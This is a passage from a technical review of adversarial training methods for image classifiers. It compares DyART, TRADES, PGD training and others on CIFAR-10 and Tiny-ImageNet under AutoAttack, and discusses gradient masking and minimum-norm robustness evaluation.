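For networks with batch normalisation, DyART also limits the length of the gradient, to 0.1 on CIFAR-10. This clipping prevents a flat crossing from causing a huge update, but it acts on the gradient of the whole batch, so one image with a very flat crossing can still dominate the update's direction. None of these safeguards stops the nearest boundary point from jumping or switching between equally near points.

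The search makes DyART slow. On one graphics processor, an update of a ResNet-18 took 1,171 milliseconds with DyART, 573 with TRADES, 531 with ten-step PGD training and 46 with ordinary training. Cutting the search from 20 iterations to ten reduced DyART's time to 743 milliseconds, still 40% longer than PGD training.

DyART did reduce the boundary's movement in the wrong direction. For the ordinarily trained network, Xu and colleagues found that the boundary moved towards 29.2% of images less than 4/255 away under a PGD training update, and towards 15.3% under a DyART update. For the partly robust network, the share was lower with DyART in each of the three lowest distance ranges. It was also consistently lower over full training runs, but never reached zero.

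### Accuracy under AutoAttack

Better boundary movement matters only if the trained networks are more robust. Xu and colleagues compared DyART with seven other methods on CIFAR-10, using the same WideResNet design for all of them and no extra data. They averaged the weights over the course of training and used a validation set to choose among the saved networks. One of the methods, AWP (adversarial weight perturbation), perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at four l∞ budgets:

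| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% |
| AWP | 84.27% | 70.82% | 53.92% | 35.24% | 20.40% |
| PGD training | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% |
| MART | 83.37% | 70.19% | 52.91% | 35.16% | 18.80% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 83.96% | 69.11% | 50.14% | 31.57% | 16.98% |
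| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 26.45% | 13.78% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 19.01% | 7.55% |

DyART's robust accuracy is only 0.41 points higher than that of TRADES at 8/255, and it is lower at 12/255 and 16/255. DyART has a clearer advantage in clean accuracy, which is 2.6 points higher. Compared with PGD training, DyART has about the same clean accuracy and is 1.5 points more robust at 8/255.

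Average distance is a fairer test of a method that optimises distance. Estimated from the accuracies, including those at 2/255, the average distance (capped at 16/255) is about 8.6/255 for both DyART and TRADES, 8.3/255 for PGD training, 7.3/255 for MMA and 6.8/255 for GAIRAT. By this measure, following the gradient of the distance gained almost nothing over TRADES, which never computes a distance.

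TRADES's lead at larger budgets depends partly on DyART's cut-off. With r₀ = 20/255 and α = 5, DyART was more robust than TRADES at every budget, by 0.1 points at 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255, and its clean accuracy was still one point higher. But Xu and colleagues report 12 settings of DyART for this network and only one of TRADES. Training TRADES with a larger budget might also have made it more robust at 16/255.

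The 10.7-point difference between DyART and MMA at 8/255 is much larger, although both methods train at estimated boundary points. MMA's higher cap of 32/255 doesn't explain it, because DyART still reached 53.50% with a cut-off of 32/255. But the methods also differ in their search, their smoothing and how they weight images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing slope.

DyART did somewhat better relative to PGD training in networks with group normalisation. It scored 50.03% at 8/255, compared with 49.29% for TRADES and 46.27% for PGD training. These runs were half as long as those in the table. The shorter training and different normalisation together lowered the PGD network's score by 6.9 points, more than the difference between most of the methods.

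On Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-18, DyART reached 18.02% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 17.79% for MART and 16.76% for TRADES. Its clean accuracy, 49.71%, was also the highest.

### Does favouring small distances help?

Xu and colleagues attribute part of DyART's success to the extra weight it gives images near the boundary, but their tests only partly support this. They trained networks with α = 0, which presumably means a linear cost function that gives every image inside the cut-off the same weight. On CIFAR-10, with the other settings unchanged, accuracy at 8/255 was 54.78% without the extra weight and 54.69% with it. At 16/255, accuracy was 0.8 points higher without the extra weight.

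The preference did improve clean accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, raising α from 0 to 5 increased clean accuracy from 46.19% to 49.71%, while accuracy at 8/255 stayed at about 18%. The shape of the cost function therefore seems to affect the balance between clean accuracy and robustness at large budgets, but to make little difference to robustness at 8/255.

### Taking the method apart

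Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, investigated which parts of DyART produce its robustness. They started from the hinge loss that Elsayed and colleagues apply to the linear estimate of the distance, and made several changes to bring it closer to DyART. They trained a VGG-16, an older and smaller convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without weight averaging.

They tested each network at 8/255 with AutoAttack and with one of its four attacks, APGD with the cross-entropy loss. The table shows the network with the best APGD accuracy for each version:

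| Training | Clean | APGD with cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear estimate | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Linear estimate after ordinary training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| The same with DyART's cost, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| The same with DyART's cost, λ = 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Distance from FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
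| Distance from FAB, smoothed boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The fifth row has the best score under the single attack but a score near zero under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's other three attacks must therefore have found errors for about 49% of the test images after APGD with cross-entropy had failed on them. Those errors were within the same budget, so the decision boundary was close to those images.

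This pattern suggests gradient masking, although Brooks and colleagues don't discuss it. The network may have become flat around its images, which inflates the linear estimate, or its logits may have grown so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy vanished. AutoAttack's targeted version of APGD avoids the second problem by using a rescaled logit gap, but the results don't show which attack found the errors. Running APGD again with the logit gap as its loss would help distinguish the two causes.

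Brooks and colleagues conclude that starting with ordinary training and penalising small distances more heavily both greatly improve robustness, and that a more accurate distance doesn't necessarily help. All three conclusions rest on accuracy under the APGD attack with cross-entropy. The two supposed improvements raised that accuracy from 14.29% to 49.26%, but raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 0% to 0.13%. Training may simply have made APGD worse at finding adversarial examples. The low scores with FAB are equally hard to interpret, particularly because the paper doesn't explain how training differentiates the distance that FAB returns.

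They also conclude that an accurate gradient of the distance greatly improves robustness. DyART's 33.24% under AutoAttack supports this, and the small drop from 33.52% shows no sign of masking. But none of the other networks differs from DyART only in lacking the full gradient, so the experiment doesn't isolate that gradient's effect.

DyART's full gradient also doesn't guarantee real robustness. Brooks and colleagues report a second DyART network, chosen for its clean accuracy of 84.89%, that scored 18.77% under APGD with cross-entropy but 0.01% under AutoAttack. They didn't train a VGG-16 with PGD or TRADES, so their results don't show whether 33.24% robust accuracy at 72.81% clean accuracy is good for this architecture.

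### What the leading networks use

The most robust networks on RobustBench come from adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks for the l∞ budget of 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. Their average accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.44%, slightly below DyART's score without extra data. The best, a WideResNet called MeanSparse, reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. It has roughly ten times as many weights as the network in the DyART comparison, with 94 layers instead of 28 and a width factor of 16 instead of 10.

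Training sets have also grown. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading networks often combine adversarial training with large sets of generated images. The largest training run it describes used 300 million distinct images, 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10's training set, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) argue that such rankings can't show whether a better score comes from the training method, because the networks also differ in design, training length and data. They also warn that very large generated datasets may make training and test data less clearly separate, which would make networks look more robust than they are.

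Xu and colleagues' results with DyART give one estimate of how much extra data can help. When they added 10 million generated images to the training of the same WideResNet design, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose by 9.2 points to 63.89%, and clean accuracy rose by 8.1 points to 93.69%. They also trained for 1,200 passes instead of 200, so the extra data may not account for the whole gain. Still, the gain in robust accuracy was about six times DyART's advantage over PGD training and more than 20 times its advantage over TRADES.

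Even without extra data, a change outside the training objective can matter more than the objective. In Pan and Yao's tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PGD training scored 44.33% under AutoAttack without weight averaging and 50.49% with it, while clean accuracy fell from 85.35% to 82.36%. Label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, may account for part of the difference, because the benchmark's standard settings combine it with weight averaging. If only one method in a comparison uses weight averaging, readers could easily mistake its effect for that of a better loss.

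The objective can still matter despite these results. Habibi and colleagues cite scaling studies arguing that more computation alone is unlikely to bring current adversarial training to human-level robustness, and that progress will need more efficient training and better network designs. Their own network, which is made of coupled oscillators and uses no adversarial training, scored 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for classifiers with random behaviour. This score can't be compared directly with the 75.28% on RobustBench because the attack is different.

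Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric reason why distances stay small. They sampled images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to a single class, most of which would look like noise to a person. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in only about 10 to 20. A region that extends in nearly every dimension, as the one containing these sampled images does, passes close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, and images lay farther from those regions. This correlation doesn't prove that shrinking the regions would move the boundary farther from images.

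### Distance as a measure of robustness

The distance is useful for comparing trained networks, whether or not it is a good training objective. DyART is more robust than TRADES at 8/255 and less robust at 12/255, so their curves of robust accuracy against perturbation budget cross, at about 9/255. A test at one budget would not show this, but minimum-norm attacks estimate the whole curve.

Scionis and colleagues build a combined test from several such attacks and keep the shortest successful perturbation for each image. To choose the attacks, they start with none and repeatedly add or extend the run that improves the distance estimates most per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They chose the attacks using 17 networks and tested the choice on 13 others.

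With 12,000 queries per image, the combined test estimated the whole curve at least as well as AutoAttack for 10 of the 13 networks under l∞ and 12 under l2. The standard for these comparisons was the shortest perturbation found by any attack in the paper's own pool, and AutoAttack's curve had to be reconstructed from its results at ten budgets. At the single l∞ budget that RobustBench uses, the combined test matched or beat AutoAttack for only five of the 13 networks.

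Scionis and colleagues rank the networks by comparing each one with an imaginary network whose distance for every image is the largest that any real network achieves. A network's score, the Defense Optimality Index, is the area under its robust accuracy curve divided by the area under the imaginary network's curve.

For example, suppose one network has distances of 1, 5 and 3 for three images, and another has 2, 2 and 2. The imaginary network has distances of 2, 5 and 3. The averages are 3, 2 and 3.33, and dividing the first two by the third gives scores of 90% and 60%. The index therefore measures on test images what the naive objective is meant to maximise on training images, and it is just as sensitive to a few very large distances. The scores can also change when someone adds a network to the comparison.

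The pool of 20 CIFAR-10 networks includes one trained with DyART. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 is close to the 63.89% that Xu and colleagues report for DyART with generated images, so it is probably that version. The DyART network ranked fifth under l∞, with an index of 79.5%. The top network, which Gowal and colleagues trained with generated images, scored 87.7%. Cui and colleagues' network came second with 83.8%. Its training loss is a modified form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence in TRADES.

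DyART ranked slightly lower by average distance than by accuracy at 8/255. Its network was more accurate at that budget than one from Pang and colleagues (64.7% to 62.6%) but scored lower on the average-distance index (79.5% to 81.7%). This may be partly because DyART's training gives no reward for distance beyond 16/255. But the networks in this pool also differ in design and training data, so we can't tell from the ranking which training method is better.

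DyART enlarged distances to the decision boundary under l∞, but its network ranked only eleventh under both l1 and l2, and fifteenth under l0, which counts how many values an attacker changes.

A minimum-norm test can also save computation in comparing a new network with an established one. More queries can only lower a network's estimated curve. If the new network's curve after 4,000 queries is below the established network's curve after 12,000, more queries on the new network can't put it ahead. A stronger attack could still change the result by lowering the established network's curve.

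The attacks in the pool all follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test unreliable for networks whose gradients are hidden or distorted. If every attack failed for that reason, the network would appear to have large distances to the decision boundary. Adding Square Attack could help, but it missed many of the errors in the MMA network.
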